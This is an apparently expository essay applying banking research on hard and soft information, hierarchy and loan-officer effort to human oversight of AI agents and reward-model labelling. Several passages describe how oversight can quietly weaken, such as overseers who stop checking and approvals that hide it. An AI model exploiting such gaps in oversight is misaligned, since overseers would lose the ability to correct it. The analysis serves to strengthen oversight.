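# What relationship lending research shows about information only human overseers hold

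## Hard and soft information, in banks and in AI oversight

In relationship lending, a bank relies on what it learns about a borrower through repeated contact. Most of this lending goes to small firms, which seldom have audited accounts or a bond rating and are hard for outsiders to judge. A loan officer meets the borrower, gathers information, and makes or recommends the decision. Some of what the officer learns never reaches a form, a score or a superior. Economists have studied for decades when officers gather such knowledge, when banks lose it and what it is worth. People who oversee AI systems face a related problem, because they also judge partly on things nobody wrote down and pass on their judgment as a click, a grade or a short comment. But findings about banks don't automatically apply to AI, so each inference from one to the other needs its own support.

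An imaginary borrower owns a firm that makes shop fittings and asks a bank for $250,000 to buy a cutting machine. Her credit file holds a credit score, two years of tax returns and a statement of her income, cash, debts and collateral. *Understanding the “Soft” Side of Small Business Lending* (Ailts Campeau, Clement and Ebben, 2026) reports much the same list from loan officers at seven small banks in the American Midwest. She looks middling on this file, because profits fell last year and one customer accounts for a third of sales.

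A loan officer who has known the owner for nine years knows that profits fell because she kept her fitters on through a slow winter, and that in an earlier bad year she phoned the bank before she missed a payment. But the officer also knows that her brother, who owns 40 percent of the firm, wants to sell, and that her daughter, who runs the workshop better than he does, may leave. Such family matters come up often in small-business lending. Uzzi and Gillespie, in *What Small Firms Get Capital and at What Cost*, interviewed 26 staff at eleven Chicago-area banks and found that an owner's private life and the firm's finances are intertwined. One banker said of heirs with unequal talent and relatives who would not give up stock, "Can't see that on a balance sheet".

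### What makes information hard or soft

Hard information can be recorded, usually as numbers, and means the same to someone who did not collect it. Soft information is difficult to record or verify, and it loses meaning when separated from the person who gathered it. In *Information*, their survey of the research, Liberti and Petersen (2018) describe the distinction as a matter of degree, with most real information somewhere between the two ends.

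Information is hard when it means the same thing to everyone who reads it, and a number doesn't guarantee that. Sales of $10 million qualify, but if a bank graded every borrower's honesty from 1 to 5, one officer's 3 would not reliably match another's. Because a hard fact can be understood from the record alone, one person (or a phone app) can collect it and somebody else can decide, provided that someone knew beforehand what to ask for. With soft information, often nobody did. The officer who took the fittings maker's phone call years ago had no idea that it would bear on a cutting machine, so there was no obvious heading to file it under.

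Hardening means turning soft information into a score, category or document that others can use. American credit bureaus did this on a large scale in the nineteenth century, when railways and the telegraph let merchants sell to customers they had never met. The bureaus gathered facts and rumours from local lawyers, bankers and traders and reduced them to two ratings, one for a firm's wealth and one for its general credit, which distant merchants could use to extend credit. Subscribers who paid extra could visit the bureau and read the full report. Liberti and Petersen cite historical work showing that these reports predicted business failures better than the published ratings did. It is unclear how much of this loss of information was unavoidable, because the bureaus also had a commercial reason to leave their best material out of the published ratings.

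Liberti and Petersen give a modern example of this loss, reproducing the form on which loan officers at an international bank grade a client's business. On one line, officers grade the management's "ability to act decisively" from proven and very strong down to "hopeless". Two neighbouring grades on that line have identical wording, "Good, but Untested", and the form doesn't record why an officer picks one over the other. Liberti and Petersen leave open whether the form adds anything to the bank's hard data.

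### Scores, relationships and the approval chain

Credit scoring is the purest use of hard information. In its simplest form a lender takes a fixed set of numbers about the applicant, x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight that reflects how well it predicted repayment in the past, and adds them up:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The lender approves the loan if S is above a cutoff. Anything not among the x's has, in effect, a weight of zero, so the fittings maker's phone call doesn't affect the decision, although her payment record does.

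In relationship lending, the bank relies heavily on the loan officer's own picture of the borrower. Berger and Udell (2001), in *Small Business Credit Availability and Relationship Lending*, modelled the officer as the holder of the bank's soft information. This creates a problem for the bank because its managers cannot fully check what the officer knows or whether the officer's interests match theirs. In the model, a small, closely held bank with few layers of management handles this problem best.

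The FDIC's *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024) shows how far real banks fit this picture. The FDIC, the US deposit insurer, surveyed about 1,300 banks in 2022 and early 2023, and it counts a bank as large if it has at least $10 billion in assets. A loan application at a large bank may start with a loan officer, go to a senior officer and end with an executive or a committee. Hierarchical distance is the number of organisational levels between the person who gathers the information and the person who decides. The number of approval levels is a poor measure of this distance. For a $250,000 loan, 58 percent of large banks let the first approver sign alone, compared with 43 percent of small banks, so small banks are not simply flatter. They differ from large banks in who has met the borrower. Someone with a say in the decision meets the applicant at 89 percent of small banks, compared with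 39 percent of large ones.

Small and large banks also rely on different kinds of information, though the difference is smaller than the stereotype suggests. The FDIC found that for loans of $250,000, 92 percent of small banks and 61 percent of large ones consider a loan officer's assessment in most or all cases. About 46 percent of large banks use a scoring model that can approve or refuse some loans with no human discretion, but only 11 percent would let it approve a loan as big as the fittings maker's.

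The loan officer's view is not necessarily better. *Making Sense of Soft Information*, a study of a large American credit union whose officers have wide authority, begins with the concern that people misread what borrowers tell them and so make worse loans.

### Why knowledge is missing from a record

A fact can be absent from a credit file for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

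Sometimes information is missing because nobody looked for it. The officers whom Ailts Campeau and colleagues interviewed wanted business plans to name the founder's advisers and to work through what might go wrong, but they had rarely seen a plan that did either. A bank that wants this information can easily ask for it on its template. When information takes real effort to collect, someone also needs a reason to collect it. Research that Liberti and Petersen review suggests that mortgage lenders had little reason to do so once they could sell their loans to investors who saw only the hard data.

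Other knowledge goes unrecorded because recording it would take more effort than anyone expects it to be worth. Nine years of conversations with the fittings maker would fill hundreds of pages, most of them useless. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gives the classic account of such knowledge. It argues that much of what an economy runs on is knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place, which no central planner could assemble from statistics. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living from knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half-empty. The shipper could tell anyone who asked, but there is too much knowledge of this kind, and it goes stale too fast, to be worth sending to the centre. Hayek's answer was to leave decisions to the person on the spot and let prices carry what everyone else needs. Another answer is to make recording easier.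 Software that transcribes and searches meetings can make more of this knowledge worth recording, since nothing about it prevents it from being written down.

A loan officer can write "she is honest" in three words, but the approver learns little from them, because the officer may mean something different by "honest" than the approver does, may like the borrower or may have a lending target to meet. Economists call a fact verifiable when both parties to a contract and any third party who has to enforce it would interpret it the same way. Writing longer notes doesn't make the officer's opinion verifiable. A track record can help, since the bank can compare an officer's past opinions with what borrowers went on to do. A personal stake can also help. On one online lending platform, according to research that Liberti and Petersen cite, loans endorsed by a friend earned higher returns when the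 friend also put money in, and lower returns when the friend only endorsed.

People also know things they cannot put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this tacit knowledge and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. A loan officer may likewise leave a meeting uneasy about a business owner without knowing why, and a superior who insists on a written reason may well get an invented one. The bank can let the officer act on the unease. It can also record many of the officer's judgments without reasons and check them against later defaults.

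That last option matters because machines can sometimes learn tacit knowledge. Face-recognition software, for example, learned from labelled pictures without anyone stating the rule. It is less certain whether first impressions of borrowers should be treated this way. Liberti and Petersen cite one study of online loans in which people who looked trustworthy in their photographs defaulted less, and another in which good-looking borrowers got cheaper loans but did not default less.

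People also withhold information on purpose, and better forms do little to prevent this. The fittings maker may have mentioned her brother in confidence, and Uzzi and Gillespie note that owners limit the private facts they share for fear of misuse. An officer can also have their own reasons to stay silent, such as an earlier loan that now looks unwise.

### How people oversee AI systems

An overseer is a person who judges, approves, corrects or stops what an AI system does, in training or in use. Much of this work happens before a system is released. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the developer uses many of these choices to train a reward model, which scores the system's outputs during further training. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, about 40 contractors marked the answers.

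Oversight continues once the system is in use. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and developers often set them to pause before a risky action until a person approves or refuses it. Other overseers read logs of what an agent has already done, usually a sample or the cases an automatic monitor has flagged.

AI systems now do part of this work themselves. In 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method in which a model, instead of human raters, used a written list of principles to choose the less harmful of two answers. AI judges have since taken on much routine grading and monitoring, because they are cheap and can read far more than people can. People still write the instructions, check samples and handle the cases the judges escalate.

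The analogy with relationship lending is an inference, and it looks strong for some oversight work but weak for some of the rest. It is clearest in approvals. An agent at a software company might ask to delete a database labelled "test", and an engineer might refuse because she remembers that a colleague moved a customer's live data there last week. Unless someone asks her why, the log will record her refusal but not her reason. A contractor who compares two answers to a stranger's question is much less like a loan officer. The contractor has no history with the stranger, sees the same text an AI judge would, and may bring nothing the judge lacks beyond general experience and taste.

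### A boundary that moves

A pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns human judgments into training data, scores, rules or approvals for an AI system. Information is human-only, relative to a given pipeline at a given time, if a person has it and no step of the pipeline takes it in. If the engineer types her reason into a comment box and the agent reads the comments, the fact about the database stops being human-only. If the company later removes the box, the next such fact will be human-only again, even though neither people nor machines have changed. Private information is the broader term for anything relevant to a decision that one party, person or model, knows and the other does not. The agent may have private information too, such as the contents of ten thousand lines of logs that the engineer never opened.

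The boundary between hard and soft information can shift a long way, as an example from finance shows. Around 1960 a vice president at the brokerage Merrill Lynch asked James Lorie, a professor at the University of Chicago, what American shares had returned over the long run. Lorie did not know but offered to find out for a grant of $50,000. The resulting database made share returns a textbook example of hard information. In banking, Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) point to evidence that credit scoring gave bank staff a standard language, which made it easier to pass information up the hierarchy. They also raise the possibility that technology has changed the limits on what soft information a bank can transmit.

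Language models shift the boundary between hard and soft information further. Liberti and Petersen could still treat text as a typical sign of soft information, and early programs that scored text by counting words made bad mistakes. They rated a plain statement of how many shares Dell had outstanding as very good news, because "company", "share" and "outstanding" were all on the list of positive words. Current models can easily read such a sentence, so there is no longer much reason to think that only people can use knowledge because it is written in prose. The other obstacles remain. A model cannot read what nobody noticed or wrote down, and it has no special means of checking an officer's word that a borrower is honest.

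The practical question is which judgments in overseeing AI rest on knowledge that only people hold, where training and monitoring discard that knowledge, and whether oversight could keep it without giving up what machines do better. Banks have faced a similar choice between human judgment and models for decades, and in many cases lending decisions based on a model turned out better than those made by people.

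## Why people gather less when someone else decides

A loan officer has to make an effort to learn anything that a scoring model doesn't already include. Visits and phone calls take hours that the officer could spend on something else, and an officer who expects head office to decide on other grounds has less reason to make them. Economists have modelled this problem for firms in general, for banks and, more recently, for people who work alongside an AI. Their models show what follows from certain assumptions about people, but don't measure what happens in real banks.

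### Two divisions and four units of capital

Stein sought to explain why a large bank that buys a small one often cuts profitable small-business loans in *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2000, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002). He imagines a loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas. If the officer also runs the bank, he can lend based on what he learns about local firms. If he works for a large group, a superior may decide that prospects look better in Tulsa and cut his budget, which wastes his research.

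The model simplifies this to a firm with two divisions. Each has a manager and two possible projects, such as loans to two local businesses. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the others. The firm has four units of capital, and each project can take zero, one or two. A good project earns g(1) on one unit and g(2) on two, and a bad project earns b(1) on one unit. The second unit always earns less than the first. Even so, g(2) is larger than g(1) + b(1), so a manager with one good project, one bad project and two units should put both units into the good one. Stein gives b(1) = 0.05, g(1) = 0.10 and g(2) = 0.19 as reasonable values.

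Managers don't know at the start which projects are good. A manager who makes an effort has some chance of learning the quality of both his projects, and otherwise learns nothing. More effort raises that chance, but each additional unit of effort raises it by less.

Suppose first that the managers are independent and each has two units. A manager who knows nothing puts one unit into each project and expects to earn g(1) + b(1), or 0.15. Knowledge doesn't help him if both projects are good or both are bad, because one unit in each is still the best he can do. In the other half of cases he moves both units to the good project and earns g(2) instead. His expected gain from being informed is therefore

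D = (g(2) − g(1) − b(1)) / 2 = (0.19 − 0.10 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.02

The manager increases his effort until the added chance of gaining D is no longer worth the added work, so anything that lowers D lowers his effort.

A chief executive now sits above both managers and can move capital between them. She does her own research, which succeeds with probability q, but even then she learns only whether a division is a "star", meaning that both its projects are good. She cannot tell a division with one good project from a division with none. Asking the managers doesn't help, because each wants as much capital as he can get and would always report two good projects. What they know is therefore soft information.

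If she finds exactly one star, she does best on Stein's values to give it all four units. The other division gets nothing, even if it has a good project and a manager who knows which one it is. For a manager with one good project and one bad one, the other division is a star a quarter of the time. So his knowledge loses a quarter of its value when the executive's research succeeds, and none when it fails:

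(1 − q)D + q × ¾D = D(1 − q/4)

At q = 1, the gain from being informed falls from 0.02 to 0.015. The chance of receiving extra capital does not make up for this, because a manager with four units puts two into each project and needs no research to do so.

The firm as a whole may still be better off, since the executive moves money to where it earns more. The table shows the firm's expected profit on its four units, leaving aside the managers' effort.

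| | Managers know nothing | Managers fully informed |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent managers | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Hierarchy with q = 1 | 0.3175 | 0.3475 |

A planner who knew everything would earn 0.35, the best possible result, and a hierarchy with informed managers comes very close. But if its managers give up on research, the hierarchy earns only 0.3175, less than the 0.34 that two fully informed independent managers earn. Informed managers add 0.03, so the hierarchy beats the independent managers only if its own managers stay informed more than 75 percent of the time (0.3175 + 0.03 × 0.75 = 0.34).

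It isn't obvious that managers would be discouraged that badly. If their chance of being informed fell in proportion to their reward, from 100 percent to 75, the two arrangements would earn the same. On these numbers, independence earns more only if that chance falls further than that and independent managers are well informed to begin with. If they know their projects less than about 44 percent of the time, even a hierarchy whose managers have given up earns more. Stein proves that managers in a hierarchy always do less research when information is soft, but he shows only that this can hurt the firm, not that it always does.

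The executive also has less reason to do research when her managers are well informed. Her research adds 0.0175 to profit if they know nothing but only 0.0075 if they are fully informed, because she then sometimes takes capital from a manager who would have used it well. When she also chooses how much effort to make, the same firm can settle into either of two patterns. In what Stein calls the "control-freak" pattern, she investigates a lot and intervenes often, and her managers stop doing research. In the "laissez-faire" pattern, the managers do the research and she leaves them alone. A firm can get stuck in the worse of the two. Stein concludes that soft information favours fewer layers of management as well as smaller firms.

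### When managers can prove what they know

All of this reverses when information is hard. Suppose the executive does no research herself, but a manager who learns something can prove it to her with probability z. A manager who can prove that both his projects are good may win a third or fourth unit of capital. One who can prove that he has a good project can stop the other division from taking his share. If he finds two bad projects, he keeps quiet, and the executive can't treat his silence as an admission because managers who found nothing are silent too, so research can only help him.

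The gain from being informed is now more than D + z/4. With z = 1 that is at least 0.27, compared with 0.02 for an independent manager. The gain is so much larger because Stein's managers care about the total output of whatever they control. To them an extra unit of capital is worth about a whole unit, while choosing the better project is worth a few hundredths. They become advocates for their divisions and work harder than they would independently. The executive also learns enough to move capital sensibly, so the hierarchy improves both effort and the allocation of capital. This is why Stein expects large banks to do well in mortgages, where lenders can decide mostly from tax returns, and badly in lending to small firms.

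The same incentive can produce too much paperwork. In Stein's model, managers can look for soft information or for information they can document, which is harder to find. With the numbers above, a manager would choose the kind he can document even if his search were only a tenth as likely to succeed. If searches for soft information always succeeded, the firm would earn 0.34 when both managers looked for it, but only a little over 0.30 when both looked for documentable information with a one-in-ten chance of finding it. Each manager ignores that the capital he wins comes out of the other division. Stein predicts that managers in such firms will work very hard on well-documented reports that give the executive little information. A milder everyday example is an academic department head who has already decided to offer somebody tenure and then collects outside letters to persuade the dean.

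### What the result depends on

Stein assumes that managers don't respond to money at all, which he acknowledges is extreme. A bank that could pay its officers according to how their loans turned out would give them a reason to do research no matter who made the decision. The executive in his model also can't make managers tell the truth. She could threaten to cut the budget of anyone she caught lying, but carrying out the threat would mean putting capital in the wrong place. And if the threat worked, she would have no reason to do the research that catches liars.

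How much she can take away also matters. If she could move only one of a division's two units, the gain from being informed would fall only to about 0.018, rather than 0.015. The manager is discouraged mainly by the possibility of having nothing left to decide.

The most disputable assumption is that the head of the firm can't make a binding promise to stay out of her managers' decisions. If she could commit to leaving each manager his two units, a large firm could get as much research from its managers as two small firms could. Stein cites work by George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, who argue that the head of a firm can always take a decision back, so only breaking up the firm makes the promise believable. The model that Stein built on assumes instead that the promise can be believable without a break-up.

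### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. A boss who knows too little about a proposal to improve on it will rubber-stamp it. The subordinate then has real authority, although the boss could still overrule him.

In the model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects are worth doing, and they may prefer different ones. The subordinate gets a benefit b from his own favourite and a smaller benefit βb from the boss's, where β measures how well their interests agree. With probability E, the boss learns enough to choose for herself. If she has formal authority, the subordinate's knowledge matters only when she is ignorant, so becoming informed is worth (1 − E)b to him. If he has formal authority, it is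 worth (1 − βE)b. With E = 0.6 and β = 0.5, becoming informed is worth 0.4b to him under the boss's authority and 0.7b under his own.

The two models differ on hard information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss with formal authority discourages her subordinate from gathering information even if he can prove everything he knows, because once she is informed she chooses the option she prefers. In Stein's model, a manager gets more capital by proving what he knows, so losing authority can make him work harder. Of the two, only Stein's model gives a reason why large banks should struggle more with small-business loans than with credit cards.

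Aghion and Tirole also look at how a boss can keep formal authority and still encourage initiative. In their model, a firm can benefit from giving her more subordinates than she can supervise properly, because they know she won't have time to interfere. Promising to take afternoons off wouldn't work, since she could break the promise. She can also build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters.

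Subordinates may also stop passing on what they already know. Suppose a subordinate has information that would make it easier for the boss to investigate. If he shares it, she is more likely to choose for herself, which gives him βb. If he keeps it, he has a chance e of being informed himself and getting b. He therefore withholds it whenever β is less than e, so a subordinate who knows a lot and disagrees with the boss has the most reason to keep quiet.

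Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model from cases such as embezzlement or tax evasion, where everybody knows beforehand what counts as wrong and closer checking improves behaviour. Their result, that checking can make people work less, applies when somebody has to find out what the right decision is.

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening tested the model in *The Lure of Authority* (2013), a laboratory experiment in Zurich, mostly with students. Each pair of participants chose one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid both players a small sum. Of the others, one was best for the first player, another was best for the second, and the rest paid nothing. Each player decided how large a chance to buy, from 0 to 100 percent, of seeing every card. The player without authority could only recommend a card.

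Effort moved in the directions the model predicts, but subordinates made less effort than it predicts. Depending on the payoffs, they should have bought a 25 or 35 percent chance of seeing the cards. Between 30 and 50 percent of them bought none, although a small chance cost almost nothing. People in charge spent more than they should have. Fehr and colleagues also found that players who had handed over authority and then been overruled were less willing to hand it over again, even when doing so would have earned them more. People seem to dislike being overruled for its own sake, so the formulas above may understate how many give up.

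### When an AI holds the authority

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, keep Aghion and Tirole's set-up but give the boss an AI that investigates for her. The AI finds the right answer with probability E, without effort. The boss then decides whether the AI or the human worker has the final say. Whichever does not have the final say can still supply information when the other has found nothing.

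The worker's reward for becoming informed is again (1 − E)b if the AI decides and (1 − βE)b if the worker decides. Giving the AI authority therefore reduces the worker's effort, and so does improving the AI, whoever decides. Athey and colleagues compare this to falling asleep at the wheel.

An example shows how much this can reduce the boss's payoff. Suppose the boss gets 1 from her favourite project and 0.9 from the worker's, while the worker gets 1 from his own favourite and 0.5 from the boss's. Effort lowers the worker's payoff in proportion to its square, so that a worker with no AI would always find the answer. The boss's expected payoffs are then as follows.

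| Chance that the AI finds the answer | Human's chance, AI decides | Human's chance, human decides | Payoff, AI decides | Payoff, human decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

In the example, a mediocre AI leaves the boss worse off than no AI, because the human's effort falls by more than the AI contributes. She should let the human decide while the AI is mediocre, and let the AI decide once it finds the answer about 88 percent of the time, even though the human then does almost nothing. The example generously assumes that the human would always find the answer on his own. If he would find it only 80 percent of the time, a boss who let him decide would earn 0.74 with the mediocre AI and 0.72 without it.

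Athey and colleagues conclude from this that a firm may do better with an AI that is less reliable than it could be, if human effort is valuable and reacts strongly to the AI's quality. If the human has the final say, the firm may even want what they call "antagonistic AI", which recommends things the human dislikes so that he works harder to avoid relying on it. These arguments weaken as AI gets better, and in their model, it is better to let AI replace the human for tasks it gets right nearly every time.

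But the AI in this model always identifies the cases where it has no answer, and the human can step in on exactly those cases. Athey and colleagues also consider an AI that sometimes recommends the wrong project, but mainly as a way to motivate people. A firm whose AI is confidently wrong in 5 percent of cases has a harder problem, because the human gets no signal about which cases need work.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who judged from job applications whether candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. Some got advice from an AI that was right about 85 percent of the time, and others from one that was right about 75 percent of the time. They knew which AI they had, and they always made the final decision. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on each application and judged candidates more accurately, though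 the difference in accuracy was statistically clear only on a scale that included their confidence. Recruiters with any AI did better than those with none, and those whose AI was always right did best. The experiment supports the claim that good advice can make people careless, but it doesn't show that firms should generally choose worse AI.

People can stop checking an AI's answers without being lazy or mistaken about the AI. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person can either accept an AI's answer or put in the effort to work the problem out. If a right answer adds 1 to the person's payoff, a wrong one subtracts 1 and the effort subtracts 0.2, working it out is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 10 percentage points more accurate than the AI. Someone who is 5 points more accurate accepts the AI's answer, and the organisation loses those 5 points of accuracy.

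### An overseer whose objections seldom count

None of these models describes a person who approves an AI agent's actions or grades its answers, so applying them to such an overseer is an inference. The software company's engineer, for example, approves or refuses an agent's requests. Suppose one request in fifty hides a problem she could find with five minutes of checking, and each problem she prevents saves her 500 minutes of repairs. If the company always acts on her objections, a check takes five minutes and saves her ten on average. If it acts on fewer than half of them, a check takes more time than it saves on average, and an engineer who cared only about her own time would stop checking.

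The log might not show the change, because she would go on approving requests and her approvals would look the same as when she was checking them. If the company used them to train a reward model, it would be training on approvals she had given without investigating. A falling number of objections could also make the agent look safer than it was.

Stein's reversal probably applies here too. If the company acts on objections that come with proof, such as a line in a log, the engineer has much more reason to look for problems she can prove than to ask colleagues what they are working on. Yet asking is how she might learn that a database labelled "test" holds a customer's live data. A company that demanded written evidence for every objection could get thorough reports on minor faults and no warning about the database.

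The inference is weaker when acquiring the knowledge takes no effort. An engineer who happens to remember that a colleague moved the data doesn't have to investigate, so being ignored can't stop her from learning it. It can still stop her from mentioning it if she expects to lose the resulting argument. The inference is also weaker for a contractor who checks answers against a fixed list of rules, because the employer can check the work against the same list.

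Some people keep trying even when a machine corrects their judgments. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) examined tennis umpires before and after tournaments introduced review by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks where the ball lands. The statistically adjusted share of balls that umpires called in rose from 42.8 to 49.0 percent after review was introduced. Near the line, umpires made more mistakes on balls that landed out and fewer on balls that landed in. An overseer whose refusals are often reversed might likewise keep paying attention but start letting doubtful requests through.

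## How soft information is lost between the loan officer and the approver

A loan officer can learn about a borrower and still fail to convey that knowledge to the person who decides on the loan. Banks rarely record what their staff tell one another, so economists have had few chances to study this. For *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, Liberti and Mian (2008) obtained the 1998 credit files of all 424 corporate clients at a large multinational bank in Argentina. The files recorded what the loan officers had found out, who approved the credit, and how much they approved.

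### Grades and ratios at five approval levels

The clients were much bigger than the fittings maker's firm, with sales of more than $50 million a year and an average credit line of $16.6 million. Twenty-six loan officers took financial ratios from audited accounts, visited plants, interviewed managers and graded each firm from 1 to 7 on 18 points, such as the professionalism of its management and the quality of its technology. The bank combined the ratios and the firm's size into an objective index, and the grades into a subjective one.

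Loan officers approved 27 percent of the clients themselves. Another 37 percent went to a superior at level 2, and the rest went to levels 3, 4 and 5. Before the officer started work on a file, the bank's credit manual set the approval level from 19 facts about the application, including the amount requested, the collateral and the firm's score at the central bank. Liberti and Mian applied the manual by hand and got the actual level for all 424 firms.

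If an officer's grades lose meaning on their way up the bank, approvers at higher levels should give them less weight and rely more on the ratios. Liberti and Mian tested this with a regression, which estimates how much each item contributes to the amount of credit, holding the others fixed:

log L = a + b₁M + b₂S + b₃(S × M) + b₄H + b₅(H × M) + e

L is the amount of credit approved, S is the subjective index and H is the objective index. Both indexes are measured in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between a firm and the average. M is 1 if the decision was made at level 3 or above and 0 if it was made at level 1 or 2, and e stands for everything else. Approvers at low levels give the grades a weight of b₂ and approvers at high levels give them b₂ + b₃, so b₃ measures how much the weight changes at higher levels.

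| | Weight at levels 1 and 2 | Weight at levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's grades (S) | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| Audited ratios and firm size (H) | −0.04 | 0.80 |

Because the amounts are in logarithms, a weight of 0.41 means that a firm whose grades were one standard deviation better got about 50 percent more credit. At higher levels of approval, firms with better grades got no more credit, but a firm that scored one standard deviation better on an objective index got more than twice as much.

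Liberti and Mian suggest a reason why approvers close to the officer ignored the ratios. Officers who expected to decide themselves, or to have a close colleague decide, may have already worked the ratios into their grades. When Liberti and Mian leave the grades out of the regression, the ratios do matter at low levels of the hierarchy. If this explanation is right, a grade summed up the officer's whole view of the firm when the file stayed in the branch, but may have meant something narrower when the file was going to headquarters.

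### Separating distance from the kind of firm

The bank sent larger and riskier clients to higher levels. Average sales were $58 million among firms that officers approved themselves and $546 million at level 5. Financial ratios might be more informative for large firms, and senior approvers would then rely on ratios more even if the grades lost no information on the way up.

The manual helps with this problem because its rules contain cutoffs. In a simplified version, officers may approve requests up to $10 million and a manager has to approve anything larger. Ratios may become more informative as firms grow, but they are probably about as informative for a $10.1 million request as for a $9.9 million one. Liberti and Mian therefore added all 19 of the manual's facts to the regression, along with each fact multiplied by S and by H. These terms account for any steady change in the value of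 grades and ratios as requests get larger or riskier. The remaining variation comes mostly from the cutoffs, where similar firms went to different approvers.

The bank might also have assigned its best officers to clients they could approve themselves, which would make grades more useful at low approval levels. To rule this out, Liberti and Mian gave every officer a separate baseline and separate weights on grades and ratios, a method called fixed effects. The regression then compares only firms assessed by the same officer but approved at different levels.

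With both corrections, the weight on grades still falls by 0.68 at the higher levels and the weight on ratios rises by 0.82. But the corrections add 132 terms to a regression on 424 firms, so the estimates are imprecise. The true fall in the weight on grades could plausibly be between 0.1 and 1.3.

### Down the hall or in another city

The change happened mostly at level 3. Level 2 approvers gave the grades almost as much weight as the officers did. At level 3, the weight on grades dropped sharply and the weight on ratios jumped. The weight on grades stayed about as low at levels 4 and 5.

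Approvers also begin to sit in other branches at level 3. Every level 2 approver worked in the same branch as the loan officer, and no approver at level 4 or 5 did. At level 3, 17 firms had an approver in the officer's branch and 37 had one in another branch, so Liberti and Mian could compare approvers of the same rank. Those in other branches relied more on ratios and less on grades, but with only 54 firms, the estimated difference for grades (−0.36) is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The evidence that location matters more than rank is therefore mainly the difference for ratios and the sudden change at level 3.

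Senior approvers discounted an officer's grades much less if the officer had been with the bank for seven years or more, perhaps because they had dealt with that officer often enough to know what a 5 from him meant. This result is fragile, since it loses statistical significance if officers are instead divided at the median of six years.

The size of the drop also seems to depend on the kind of grade. The weight on grades for management quality and competitive position fell by about 0.5 at the higher levels, compared with about 0.2 for grades that an approver could partly check, such as the outlook for the industry or the firm's access to other lenders. The margins of error overlap, but we would expect this pattern if approvers discount what they can't verify.

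### What the Argentine files leave open

Several explanations fit these results. Officers knew in advance who would decide, so they may have put less work into grades for distant approvers, as Stein's model predicts. They may have distorted their grades to get the decision they wanted. Or the grades may have been just as good, but an approver who did not know the officer could not interpret them. Liberti and Mian doubt that distortion explains much, because officers had the same reason to distort grades when a level 2 superior decided. They do not settle how much of the loss comes from weaker effort and how much from poor communication.

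The grades were also already partly hard information. The bank's form defined a 5 for professionalism as professionals "at all key positions" in operations and management, and the officer had to fit what he knew into such categories before anyone else saw it. Whatever didn't fit is missing from the data. Liberti and Mian therefore measured how much less weight approvers gave to a hardened summary as distance increased, and the loss of knowledge that never reached the file could be larger. An approver down the hall could ask the officer why he gave a grade, which may partly explain why grades counted for more when the two worked close together.

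It is also unclear whether the bank lost money. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between firms approved at high and at low levels, so approvers who ignored the officers' grades did not visibly lend worse. This is a weak test, because Argentina's 2001 economic crisis probably caused many sound firms to fail along with the weak ones, and the data exclude applicants the bank rejected.

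Ignoring a loan officer's opinion can even improve lending decisions. *Making Sense of Soft Information Interpretation* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) found that using soft information led to worse loans at an American credit union when officers were busy, before weekends and around national holidays. The same was true when the officer had previously worked in sales, and when both officer and borrower were men. An approver who doesn't know the officer's mood or habits may therefore be right to treat the officer's opinion with caution.

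### Adding a layer of management in India

Comparisons between large and small banks fit the idea that hierarchy hinders the use of soft information. Berger, Miller and colleagues (2002), in *Does Function Follow Organizational Form?*, found that large banks are less willing than small ones to lend to firms without formal financial records. They also lend at a greater distance, deal with borrowers more impersonally and have shorter relationships with them. But large and small banks differ in many ways besides the number of people between the loan officer and the decision.

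*How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* (Skrastins and Vig, 2019) followed the same branches of a state-owned bank before and after the bank changed their hierarchy. The bank had about 2,000 branches across India. In the smallest ones, a junior manager dealt directly with borrowers and ran the office. If a branch's deposits and loans stayed above a fixed threshold for two years, the bank upgraded it and put a more senior manager in charge. It downgraded branches that shrank. About 500 branches changed level between 1999 and 2006.

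Skrastins and Vig looked at first-time loans to individuals of under 500,000 rupees, then about $11,000. A junior manager could approve these in any branch, and the average loan was only about $1,300. After an upgrade the junior manager could still approve them, but now had a superior in the branch who could overrule the decision. The basic comparison was

outcome = branch effect + quarter effect + d × level + error

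The branch effect removes lasting differences between branches, and the quarter effect removes changes that affect the whole bank at once, so d measures the effect of one more layer. To account for possible changes in local demand for credit, Skrastins and Vig also compared branches only with others in the same district and quarter, and got similar results for lending.

Branches with more layers were more often in big cities, where customers differ in many ways from those elsewhere, so a simple comparison of branches would have given the wrong answer. In branches with the most layers, 2.4 percent of debt became seriously overdue within a year, compared with 4.6 percent in branches with the fewest.

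Within the same branch, one more layer reduced lending to new borrowers by 9.9 percent. The branch took on 4.5 percent fewer borrowers and lent each of them about 5.4 percent less. Loan sizes also became more alike. Head office set the interest rates, so loan size was one of the few ways a manager could treat a borrower he trusted differently from one he didn't.

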